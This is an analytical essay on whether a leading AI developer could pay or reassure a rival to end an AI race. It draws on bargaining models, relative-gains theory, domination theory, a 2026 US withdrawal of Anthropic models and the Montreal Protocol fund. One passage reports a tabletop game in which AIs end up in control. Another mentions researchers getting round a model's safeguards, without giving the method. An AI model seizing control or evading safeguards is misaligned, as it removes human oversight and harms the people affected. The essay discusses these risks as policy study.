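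Diminishing returns also limit what money can do for the loser. Suppose that wealth makes up only 0.25 of the value of winning, and security and autonomy make up the other 0.75. Uncompensated defeat is still worth 0.2, half of it from wealth and half from whatever security and autonomy the loser keeps. Even if the leader made the loser as rich as itself, defeat would be worth only 0.35, just short of the required 0.37. No payout would be enough on its own, but a payout combined with a modest guarantee of security might be. These weights are invented, and a company whose shareholders want profits would put much more weight on wealth. The shortfall would grow if the trailing side had a better chance of winning, minded its rival's gains or doubted that the leader would keep its word.

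Drexler recognises part of this problem. In a later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", although extra wealth can soften competition for status. On security, the essay suggests that defences could become good enough that one party's resources would not threaten another. If so, keeping the compensation small depends on building those defences, or at least convincing the trailing side that they will work, before that side gives up the race.

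### What the leader would pay

The leader can also choose to race instead of making a deal. In the worked example it has a 70% chance of winning, so if it values the outcomes in the same way as the trailing side, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.608. A deal is better if victory is still worth more than 0.608 / 0.95, or 0.64, after the leader compensates the trailing side. The leader can therefore give up as much as 0.36, while the trailing side needs only 0.17. If each unit the leader gives up is worth one unit to the trailing side, a wide range of deals would be better for both sides than racing.

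Overconfidence can remove the room for a deal. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 90% and the trailing side puts its own at 50%, the leader will give up at most 0.23, but the trailing side wants 0.31. A leader that is 95% sure of winning and sees no extra danger in racing will give up only 0.04.

The leader could also compensate the laggard with knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological pre-eminence is very valuable, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

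Two tabletop exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show how much the leader's attitude can matter. In these games, people play governments, AI companies and AIs. In one game, a competent US government was deeply worried about AI and proposed an international pause. The United States' alternative was to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it, and the pause succeeded.

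In the other game, China had the competent government that worried about an AI takeover, and it considered American dominance unacceptable. The United States had more compute and more influence abroad, and it did not care much about the takeover risk. China had nothing to offer that the Americans wanted more than victory, and the AIs ended up in control.

These were only two games, and the organisers decided in advance which government would worry about AI and which would have more chips. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate, though one person involved thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. A few different moves might have reversed the result, so the games are more useful for finding gaps in a negotiating plan than for predicting what Washington or Beijing would accept.

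## When a state cares about its rival's gains

An offer that would satisfy a company might alarm a state, because a state may judge a deal partly by what the other side gets. Suppose China accepted $1 trillion to slow its AI programme, and the United States made $10 trillion in profits from the resulting lead. China would be richer, but it would have helped its rival gain ten times as much. Political scientists call one side's gains compared with its rival's "relative gains", and they have argued since the 1980s about how much concern over them prevents states from cooperating.

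### Grieco's formula

The argument goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a founding text of modern realism, the school that explains world politics by the struggle of states to survive. Waltz argued that each state has to protect itself because no world government protects states from one another. He concluded that an insecure state has to ask which side will gain more from a deal, instead of whether both will gain, since a rival that gains more could later turn its larger share into military power.

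Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state will turn down an agreement, or leave one, if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the deal's overall value to the state, which accepts if U is positive and refuses if U is negative. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher between old adversaries, on matters of security, and where a state can easily convert its gains into power.

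Suppose a deal would bring the trailing state 50 and the leader 100, and k is 1.2. The trailing state values the deal at 50 − 1.2 × 50 = −10, so it refuses an offer that would have made it better off. Each unit the leader transfers adds one to the trailing state's gain and takes two off the gap, so a transfer of about 3 brings the value up to zero.

Payments can therefore address a concern about relative gains, but only by narrowing the gap, which the leader may also care about. If its k is also 1.2, the original deal is worth 100 + 1.2 × 50 = 160 to the leader, and transferring about 3 cuts this to 150, a loss of 10. For this reason, a government might resist a payment that looks trivial beside its country's AI profits.

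### What the state would get without a deal

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted most of the realist picture but found two faults in Grieco's version. First, Grieco's formula is milder than his prose. If a deal brings one state 25 and the other 60, and k is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 0.5 and accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. The second fault, which matters more for an AI race, is that Grieco ignored what happens if the state refuses. Lieshout pointed out that a state may hate its ally profiting more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

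The table applies the formula, with a k of 1.2 on both sides, to several possible outcomes. All the gains are invented.

| Outcome | Trailing state gains | Leader gains | Value to trailing state | Value to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original deal | 50 | 100 | −10 | 160 |
| The original deal plus a transfer of 3 | 53 | 97 | 0 | 150 |
| An equal split | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| No deal, and the leader wins the race | 0 | 80 | −96 | 176 |
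| A deal tilted towards the leader | 45 | 105 | −27 | 177 |

If refusing means losing the race, the trailing state should take the original deal, because −10 is much better than −96. But now the leader refuses, because the deal would cut its lead from 80 to 50, even though it would bring the leader 20 more than winning the race. Both sides prefer the tilted deal to no deal, so they can still agree, though on worse terms for the trailing state than those it first turned down.

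These numbers exclude the risk of disaster and any chance that the leader loses. A trailing state that could sabotage data centres or start a war would make the fourth row worse for the leader and could demand more. Concern for relative gains makes the size of the lead part of the bargaining, but it does not by itself make a deal impossible.

### When no payment would be enough

A rival that rejects an offer may simply want a better one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore says a relative-gains problem exists only if at least one state would refuse every possible division of the benefits, because it fears that its partner will grow stronger and use that strength against it through war or economic extortion. None of the deals in the table would involve such a problem, since transferring some money produces a division that both sides prefer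 to a continued race.

By this standard, Fearon finds little evidence of relative-gains problems in the trade disputes that scholars have used to illustrate them. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community on non-tariff trade barriers, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japanese industry. Both showed governments bargaining hard for advantage, but did not show convincingly that those governments feared military threats or extortion. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate worry was "not military security, but economic well-being".

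A negotiator can test whether a rival is haggling or afraid by offering it a more generous split. If the rival accepts, it was haggling, but if it keeps rejecting better splits, it probably fears how the leader will use its new power. Fearon regards that fear as a commitment problem, because both sides would benefit from a deal if the stronger one could bind itself not to exploit its strength. Further payments would do little in that case unless they were large enough to change the balance of power, so the leader would do better to offer limits on its own conduct that the rival could check.

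### Snidal's reply: other states matter too

Grieco's formula compares a state with a single partner. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that relative gains can block cooperation between two states. If both care only about relative gains, one side's gain is always the other's loss and they have nothing to negotiate. But Snidal showed that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, because two states that cooperate both gain relative to states that stay out.

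Extending Grieco's formula to more states gives a rough idea of how their presence changes the value of the deal. Suppose a third state takes no part and gains nothing, and the trailing state compares its own gain of 50 with the average gain of the other two. That average is also 50, so the trailing state values the deal at 50 instead of −10. If three states stay out, the average falls to 25 and the value rises to 80. The concern about relative gains that led the trailing state to refuse now favors accepting, because it gains more than the others do on average.

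The result depends on how evenly a state spreads its concern. With one outsider and a k of 1.2, the trailing state would refuse only if it directed more than about 92% of its concern at the leader. With a k of 2, 75% would be enough. A state with one dangerous rival and many harmless neighbours could easily exceed either figure.

Grieco made a similar complaint in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, his 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal. He argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Snidal responded with a further proof that the result did not depend on those assumptions. But he had already acknowledged that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate world politics.

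### Powell's reply: can anyone use force?

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) questions whether states care about relative gains for their own sake. The states in Powell's model care only about how well they do themselves. They worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use those gains to attack them, and stop worrying when the losses from fighting would be too high for war to be a real option.

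In an example with invented numbers, the trailing state again gains 50 from a deal and the leader gains 100. The leader may then start a war in which each side risks possessions worth 100 and the winner takes the loser's. Before the deal the two were evenly matched, so neither could expect to profit from fighting. The deal strengthens the leader and raises its chance of victory to 75%, so an attack would win it 50 on average, minus the cost of fighting.

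If fighting costs each side 10, the leader would attack and expect to gain 40. The trailing state would gain 50 from the deal but expect to lose 60 in the attack. That would leave it at −10, as in Grieco's formula, so it refuses. If fighting costs each side 80, an attack would leave the leader 30 worse off, so it stays at peace. The trailing state would keep its 50, so it accepts, even though the leader gains twice as much.

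This example does not use k. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains Powell's later work in a similar way, saying that scholars had treated concern about relative gains as a cause of conflict when it was an effect of how secure states felt. This gives the leader a second way to get its offer accepted. Besides paying enough to narrow the gap in strength, it can help make an attack unprofitable, for instance by leaving the other side's nuclear deterrent alone. In the example, raising the cost of fighting from 10 to 50 would remove the leader's reason to attack without any payment.

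Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons to mind a rival's gains. Fearon's definition covers one of these reasons, which is that a much richer state can extort concessions by threatening to cut off trade or technology, even if it would never dare to go to war.

### The United States and China

Snidal's reply is only partly reassuring in an AI race, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and each seems to worry mostly about the other. Still, both have some reason to want a shared lead over the rest of the world. A bargain to share that lead might alarm middle powers, since it would leave them further behind.

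Powell's question has a mixed answer. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which make a major war ruinous, so neither should worry much if the other gains more from AI in hospitals, farming or films. They have more reason to worry if AI might locate submarines or stop missiles, because attacking would then be less dangerous. A rival's gains also matter because cyberattacks and export bans let one side hurt the other without starting a war.

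This suggests that a single value of k is misleading. The same government might care little if its rival gained $100 billion from selling medicines, but care a lot about a gain worth $1 billion in the rival's ability to find submarines. A deal could therefore allow unequal gains in uses of AI with little military value, and require near equality or strict limits where a lead could decide a war. But a general-purpose model may serve both civilian and military purposes, and money from civilian sales can pay for weapons.

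AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* treats the conflict between the United States and China as partial. Both want humanity to survive, but their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. The article recommends that Washington reassure Beijing that the United States does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. That would cost little money and address one of the fears that make relative gains matter.

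Reassurance would be harder if either side expected a decisive strategic advantage. Hopes for cooperation between rivals often depend on repeated dealings, in which a state keeps its word today because it wants its partner to do so tomorrow. Miller observes that this reasoning fails if one side can eliminate the other, since there may be no future dealings. On this view, the loser's ability to defend itself afterwards matters most.

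### How a modest gap in growth becomes a large one

Fast growth could turn a small advantage into a large one even without a dramatic breakthrough. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they start out equal, the American economy multiplies by 2.5 every year and the Chinese one by 2, so the ratio between them rises by a quarter each year and reaches about 9.3 after ten years.

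| Years | Faster economy | Slower economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 98 | 32 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 1,024 | 9.3 |

The gap would open far more slowly at ordinary growth rates. If two economies started at the same size, one growing by 5% a year would be about a fifth larger after ten years than one growing by 3%. Growth of 100% or more every year is speculative, since no large economy has sustained anything like it.

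Eric Drexler's case for cheap compensation assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. By that measure, the slower economy in the example, now 1,024 times its original size, has gained about three quarters as much as the faster one, so its citizens would have little to complain about. But if both countries spent the same share of income on their armed forces, the faster one's military budget would be nine times as large, and Astral Codex Ten expects that it could easily crush its rival.

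Closing such a gap with money would be expensive. To bring the ratio down to two to one in the tenth year, the faster economy would have to hand over about a quarter of its output. Reaching equality would take about 45%. Acting early, while the economies were still of similar size, would require less sacrifice. The faster country could let the slower one use the same technology, or the two could agree on a common speed limit. But sharing the technology would give the rival more power, and a speed limit would reduce the faster country's growth.

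### Terms that one capital likes and the other rejects

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that any terms would suit both the American and Chinese governments. He is criticizing *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the two countries agree to develop AI under joint supervision. Friedman notes that this plan, called Plan A, attracts Beijing with access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Those are also the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would be easier to sell in Washington, but Beijing would see it as containment.

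Inspections would not solve this, because they can only show whether each side is keeping to the terms. Better information about AI risk would not necessarily help either. Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI from an international consortium that exposed their research and limited their armed forces.

One reply from the plan's designers, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, is that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind, and that both countries have reason to fear that AI is developing too fast. This explains why Beijing might sign but does less to explain why Washington would. American leaders would have to believe that winning might bring disaster, or that their lead would not last anyway.

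Friedman's objection seems strongest when the gains are hard to divide. In the table of invented deals, the two sides could always find acceptable terms because they could divide the gains in any proportion, but real terms are harder to adjust. If a pact requires the leader to share its algorithms, the leader cannot share exactly enough to satisfy one side without alarming the other, and it cannot take the knowledge back. A payment is much easier to adjust, but it may not buy the standing that Beijing wants.

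Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Examples include hotlines, joint tests for specific dangers and conditional relief from export controls. Small steps would limit how much either country could gain on the other before the next decision. They would also leave the race mostly intact, so they suit a world where there is still time to build up to something larger.

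### Would voters reject a deal that helped a rival?

Public opinion partly determines what Washington will accept. Psychologists call the most extreme concern with relative gains "Vladimir's choice", after an Eastern European folk tale. God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

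Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested a milder version. In December 2013 they randomly assigned 2,350 American adults to read one of three descriptions of a trade policy. In the first, both countries would gain jobs. In the second, the United States would gain jobs and its partner would lose them, and in the third the reverse would happen. When the United States gained jobs, whether its partner gained or lost them made no difference to support on average. Support in those two groups was 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference well within chance.

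Some respondents differed from the average. People who scored above the median for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, liked the policy better when it hurt the other country, as did the half of the sample who believed that trade helps one country and harms the other. The American gain was the same in both versions, so nobody had to give anything up to see the partner lose. The experiment therefore could not show how many Americans would make Vladimir's choice.

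In the third group, only 22% supported the policy, even though it would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad. A payout to China would look much the same to voters who saw only its cost. A government would have to persuade them that the United States was getting something valuable in return, such as a lower risk of disaster.

In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, researchers surveyed 1,733 Americans. Some read about a plan that would benefit both countries by removing import limits. When they also read that Chinese citizens would gain much more than Americans, their support fell by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When the plan involved an unnamed country instead of China, support fell by only 0.29 points. At least some people therefore became less willing to accept a gain for their own country because China would gain more.

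The same researchers found limits to this rivalry. Other participants read about import restrictions that would help Americans and hurt Chinese citizens. Learning that the Chinese would lose more than Americans gained reduced support by 0.57 points, and many participants said they did not want to harm people. Americans seemed to want their country to come out ahead, but not to hurt its rival.

Trade is an imperfect guide to AI because voters may see AI as a weapon. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports an experiment on how Americans viewed an AI arms race with China. The experiment took place years before most people had used a chatbot. Most of the messages shown to participants hardly changed their views, though one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

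Recent polls suggest that Americans value their country's lead in AI but would give up some of it for safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI consider U.S. leadership more important. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But when Change Research made voters choose in April, most preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

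These answers suggest that a president could defend a slower pace on grounds of safety. They do not show that voters would support compensation, because accepting slower progress at home is different from paying Beijing or sharing American technology with it. A president would find it harder to defend the part of the agreement that made China stronger, especially to voters who think any Chinese gain is an American loss.

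## Why money may not make up for dependence

Even if the leader paid its rival generously and never missed a payment, it would still be strong enough to treat the rival as it liked. Some philosophers consider it a harm in itself to be subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used. They call this domination. If they are right, a trailing state could have good reason to refuse a payout that would make it richer, even if it trusted the leader's present intentions.

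### The kindly master

The best-known defender of this view is the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who took it from ancient Rome. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit described a Roman slave whose master is gentle, permissive and easy to outwit. Nobody interferes with this slave, but the Romans would not have called the slave free, because there was still a master. If the master's mood changed, or a crueller heir took over, the slave could do nothing.

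*Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes and criticises Pettit's early definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer how domination can end while the power to interfere remains. A tax office interferes with everyone, but it does not dominate citizens who control it through elections and courts. A master's kindness is no substitute for such control, because the master can abandon it at will.

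The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), adds dependence as a condition of domination and measures it by how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. Someone with a bullying employer and three other job offers is much less dependent than someone with the same employer and no other offers. Domination therefore comes in degrees, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, accepts that any degree of it takes away some freedom.

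Pettit wrote that paper partly in reply to Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the real complaint is about being made someone else's inferior. On Kolodny's view, a payout might fail because it could mark the recipient as the leader's client. Beijing's wish for equal standing with Washington fits this explanation at least as well as Pettit's.

### From persons to states

Pettit extended the idea to countries in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) and restated it in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, arguing that a people should be free from domination by other states, international agencies and multinational corporations. His rough test in *Just Freedom* (2014) is whether one people can talk frankly to another without fear or deference. A government that tones down its criticism of another country for fear of losing that country's payments fails the test, even if the payments always arrive.

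Cécile Laborde argues in *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010) that strong states can dominate weak ones not only by bullying them but also through the rules of the world economy, which weak states had little part in writing and cannot safely ignore. Similarly, an AI leader could pay its rival on time and still set the technical standards, safety rules and prices that the rival has to accept.

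Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination from outside. On that view China's claim would be weak, since its people cannot vote the government out. *The Domination of States* argues instead that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, by taking away their power to decide how to constitute themselves politically. A negotiator does not have to settle this question, because a government can keep racing out of fear of dependence whether or not its claim is valid.

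### The argument against payouts

Applied to an AI race, the argument runs as follows:

1. A payout gives the trailing side money but no check on the leader's power.
2. The leader can stop paying.
3. The trailing side cannot contest a decision to stop.
4. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot control how it does so.
5. Therefore the leader would dominate the trailing side even if it paid in full every year.

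The leader can stop yearly payments. It can't stop a lump sum it has already paid, but that money is safe only if the leader can't freeze or seize it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion in reserves that Russia's central bank owned but kept in other countries' financial systems. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could go further and take back whatever it had paid.

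Stopping the payments would interfere with a trailing side that had closed its AI programme in exchange for them. A friend who stops giving presents does not interfere in this way, because presents are not part of an exchange. The trailing side would have lost its alternative, so it would be worse off than if it had never made the deal. The leader could also use the threat of stopping the payments as leverage.

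Whether the recipient can contest the leader's decisions depends on who the parties are. Companies in the same country can go to court, while a state would have to resist in other ways, such as cutting off supplies the leader needs. A very large payout is also a form of power, so it can provide some check on the leader.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that the trailing side would still be dominated. To show that no sum of money could make up for this, it also needs the premise that the trailing side values its independence more than anything the leader could pay. People often accept dependence for good pay, and a poor country might reasonably do the same. China's spending on its own chips suggests that it values independence highly, but not that it would refuse every offer.

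### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, governments and companies outside the United States found out how quickly they could lose access to American AI. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

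Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. 150sec reported that Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

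Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign organisations waited much longer for Mythos. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos, but only to selected American organisations. Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that British banks were still without it in mid-July. On 10 September, three months after the order, the European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to the model, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

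Foreign users had few ways to challenge the decision. The order came in a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners from every country. The letter did not specify which military uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether answering a prompt over the internet counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument, but the models came back a week later because of Anthropic's talks with the government.

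The Commission told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners. However, The Next Web (2026) reported that the Commission had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, even though the American company that made the model had been willing to supply it. A company can therefore keep a promise of access only if its government allows it to. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI when he announced Fable's return.

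By October the administration had finished a "voluntary framework" for releasing advanced models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner called the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. The article accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but calls for Congress to require disclosure and court review. On Pettit's theory, too, a power to switch off dangerous AI need not dominate anyone if the people it affects can control how that power is used. Foreign users would benefit from these safeguards only if they could also go to those courts.

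The withdrawal is an imperfect test of the argument against payouts because it involved access instead of money, nobody had promised Europe permanent access, and the government gave a safety reason. But it showed that a leader can cut off its allies without warning, and that a supplier's goodwill may not protect them.

### How likely is interference?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how probable it is that someone will prevent a person from acting, so an unused power does not in itself make people unfree. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule everyone nearby but is gentle and prefers to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that he will interfere, his neighbours lose almost no freedom. By this standard, a trailing state should worry about how likely payments are to stop and ignore a theoretical power to stop them.

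Carter still thinks power can do harm, and writes that liberals often want to condemn some forms of it because of their effects on freedom. Power can reduce freedom by limiting which choices someone can combine. Suppose the leader has a 1% chance of stopping payments in any year when the recipient supports its foreign policy, and a 40% chance in any year when the recipient opposes it. A recipient that always supports the policy has about a 90% chance of receiving every payment for ten years, while one that always opposes it has less than a 1% chance. Even if the compliant recipient never loses a payment, it cannot count on both keeping the money and opposing the leader's policy, which Carter and Kramer would also count as a loss of freedom.

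The two theories differ mainly over leaders who would keep paying whatever the recipient did. Such leaders are hard to identify in advance, because governments change and a payout might have to last for decades. Rozenshtein notes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Only ten days before the June order, a presidential order had disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing for AI. Anyone who used past conduct to estimate the risk would probably have set it too low.

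Carter and Kramer still have a good argument against trying to remove every power to interfere. Almost any large group of states could ruin a smaller one if they acted together, and no agreement could entirely prevent that. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* makes the related argument that a definition of domination as the capacity to interfere either covers far too much or turns back into a concern about interference itself. A passing mugger has the capacity to rob someone, but their relationship ends when they part. The leader's power over a country that has given up its own AI would be more like a master's, since it would last and affect many decisions. Someone designing an agreement can reasonably ignore remote threats and concentrate on powers that are lasting, easy to use and very harmful to the recipient.

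### Buying a way out

Wealth can reduce dependence because it pays for alternatives. A country with a large payout could build data centres, hire researchers and buy from several suppliers, so that losing any one supplier would matter less. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts some 46 countries already investing in about 135 projects to develop AI under their own control. The June order gave them another reason to do so. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, called the order a wake-up call for Europe in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

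The alternatives already limited the damage that month. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the software weaknesses that had alarmed the government. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain. Users can also download some Chinese models and run them on their own machines, where no government can switch them off remotely. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, such Chinese models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Most of that growth cannot be a response to the June order, since low prices had been attracting users for much longer.

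But using money to become independent takes time, and it works only if there is an alternative to buy. Anthropic considered Mythos better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so a bank that lost access to it could not switch to an equally good one. Frazier also reports that France and Italy set up joint AI research with energy-rich partners because self-sufficiency would have cost too much.

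A deal to end an AI race will probably forbid the rival to spend the money on developing the most advanced AI, because the leader is paying it to stop. Ordinary customers do not face this restriction, which rules out the one alternative that would make the rival independent. The rival could still buy power stations, cyber defences and less advanced AI to help it survive a cut-off, but these would not help much if the leader's own AI became the main threat.

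### When each side needs the other

Dependence is less worrying when it is mutual, because a leader that needs the recipient's chips or minerals will be more reluctant to stop a payment. Kerry's article describes earlier research he took part in, which found that no country, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone. The researchers recommended "managed interdependence", meaning that countries should build their own capacity where it is worthwhile and rely on one another for the rest.

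Pettit considered a similar remedy, which he called "reciprocal power", in *Republicanism* (1997). If both sides can defend themselves or punish interference, neither can interfere at will. Pettit preferred legal and constitutional checks because a balance of threats leaves both sides exposed to each other. But reciprocal power is more practical for rival states because it does not need a world government.

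The June episode suggests how such a check works and how it can fail. The order cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and Rozenshtein observed that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos for American organisations alone. Keeping foreigners out then did much less harm at home, which may be one reason they waited longer.

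An intelligence explosion could end mutual dependence. A winner might use its AI to design its own chip factories or find substitutes for imported minerals, and would then no longer need the loser. *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, approaches this danger from another branch of republican thought. Deudney had earlier traced a tradition of thinkers who feared both lawless conflict and rule by a single master, and who wanted to arrange power so that its holders restrained one another. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first might be able to take over the world. If that is possible, the parties would have to build restraints into the control of the AI before anyone won.

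### A seat that changes nothing

Not every share of control is better than money. If a trailing state fills four of eleven seats on a board and the leader fills the other seven, the leader wins every vote on which they disagree. The trailing state still cannot stop the leader from harming it, so most of the domination remains, and the state may have given up a large payout for its seats.

*Just Freedom* proposes that people who lose a political decision should be able to put it down to bad luck rather than a will set against them. A member can see its defeats that way if it wins some votes, but not if it loses every important one. Votes protect a minority only if it can sometimes find allies, or if the rules stop the majority from doing certain things at all. Voting weights can help a minority find allies, and an independent tribunal can help enforce the limits on the majority.

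A tribunal could also make payments more secure. If the leader had deposited several years of payments with a neutral bank and needed arbitrators' approval to withhold them, the recipient could contest an attempt to cut it off, even without any say over the AI. It would remain exposed to the leader's other powers, but it might be better protected than a state with four useless seats.

### Three questions to ask of any offer

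- Can the leader withdraw it?
- Can the recipient contest the withdrawal?
- Can the recipient manage without it?

The table applies these questions to the two models in June 2026 and to three invented payouts.

| Offer | Can the leader withdraw it? | Can the recipient contest the withdrawal? | Can the recipient manage without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for users abroad | Yes, within hours | Hardly, since they could only complain or wait for a slow lawsuit | Mostly, by using other models |
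| Mythos 5, for the European Union | Yes, days after the offer | Only through talks with the White House | Not fully, because no other model was as good at the task |
| Yearly payments between companies in one country | Yes | Yes, in court | Yes, if it has kept a profitable business |
| Yearly payments between states | Yes | Only through diplomacy or retaliation, unless both accept arbitration | Perhaps not, if it has closed its AI programme |
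| A lump sum already spent on power stations at home | Not without force | No court could stop an attack | Yes, while the power stations run |

One safeguard against dependence can make up for a weakness in another. If a recipient can easily manage without the leader's model, it hardly matters that the leader can switch the model off. If the leader could disable the recipient's chips remotely, the recipient would need a strong right of appeal, even if the chips were in its own data centres.

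The answers may also change as AI improves. A country that could manage without the leader's best model in 2026 might need it a few years later to defend its banks and army. The recipient therefore has to ask the three questions about the world it expects after the race, when it may need the leader more and the leader may need it less.

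## A payment that worked: the Montreal Protocol fund

In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay poorer ones to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. China and India had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against these chemicals, but both joined within about two years of the agreement on payment. This is an encouraging precedent for paying states to give up a valuable technology, but a limited one, because the chemicals were used mostly for refrigeration and firefighting.

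### Why China and India stayed out

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 treaty obliged developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but only to freeze their use of the main halons at 1986 levels. Members later agreed to phase out both. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year had ten extra years to comply and could increase their use in the meantime. The treaty acknowledged that they would need money and technical help but did not say who would provide it.

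Most developing countries saw little reason to join the Montreal Protocol. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined when the London negotiations began. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and easy to make. Richer countries had industrialised with them and had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. By one estimate, China and India would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008, and both governments knew the treaty could fail without them.

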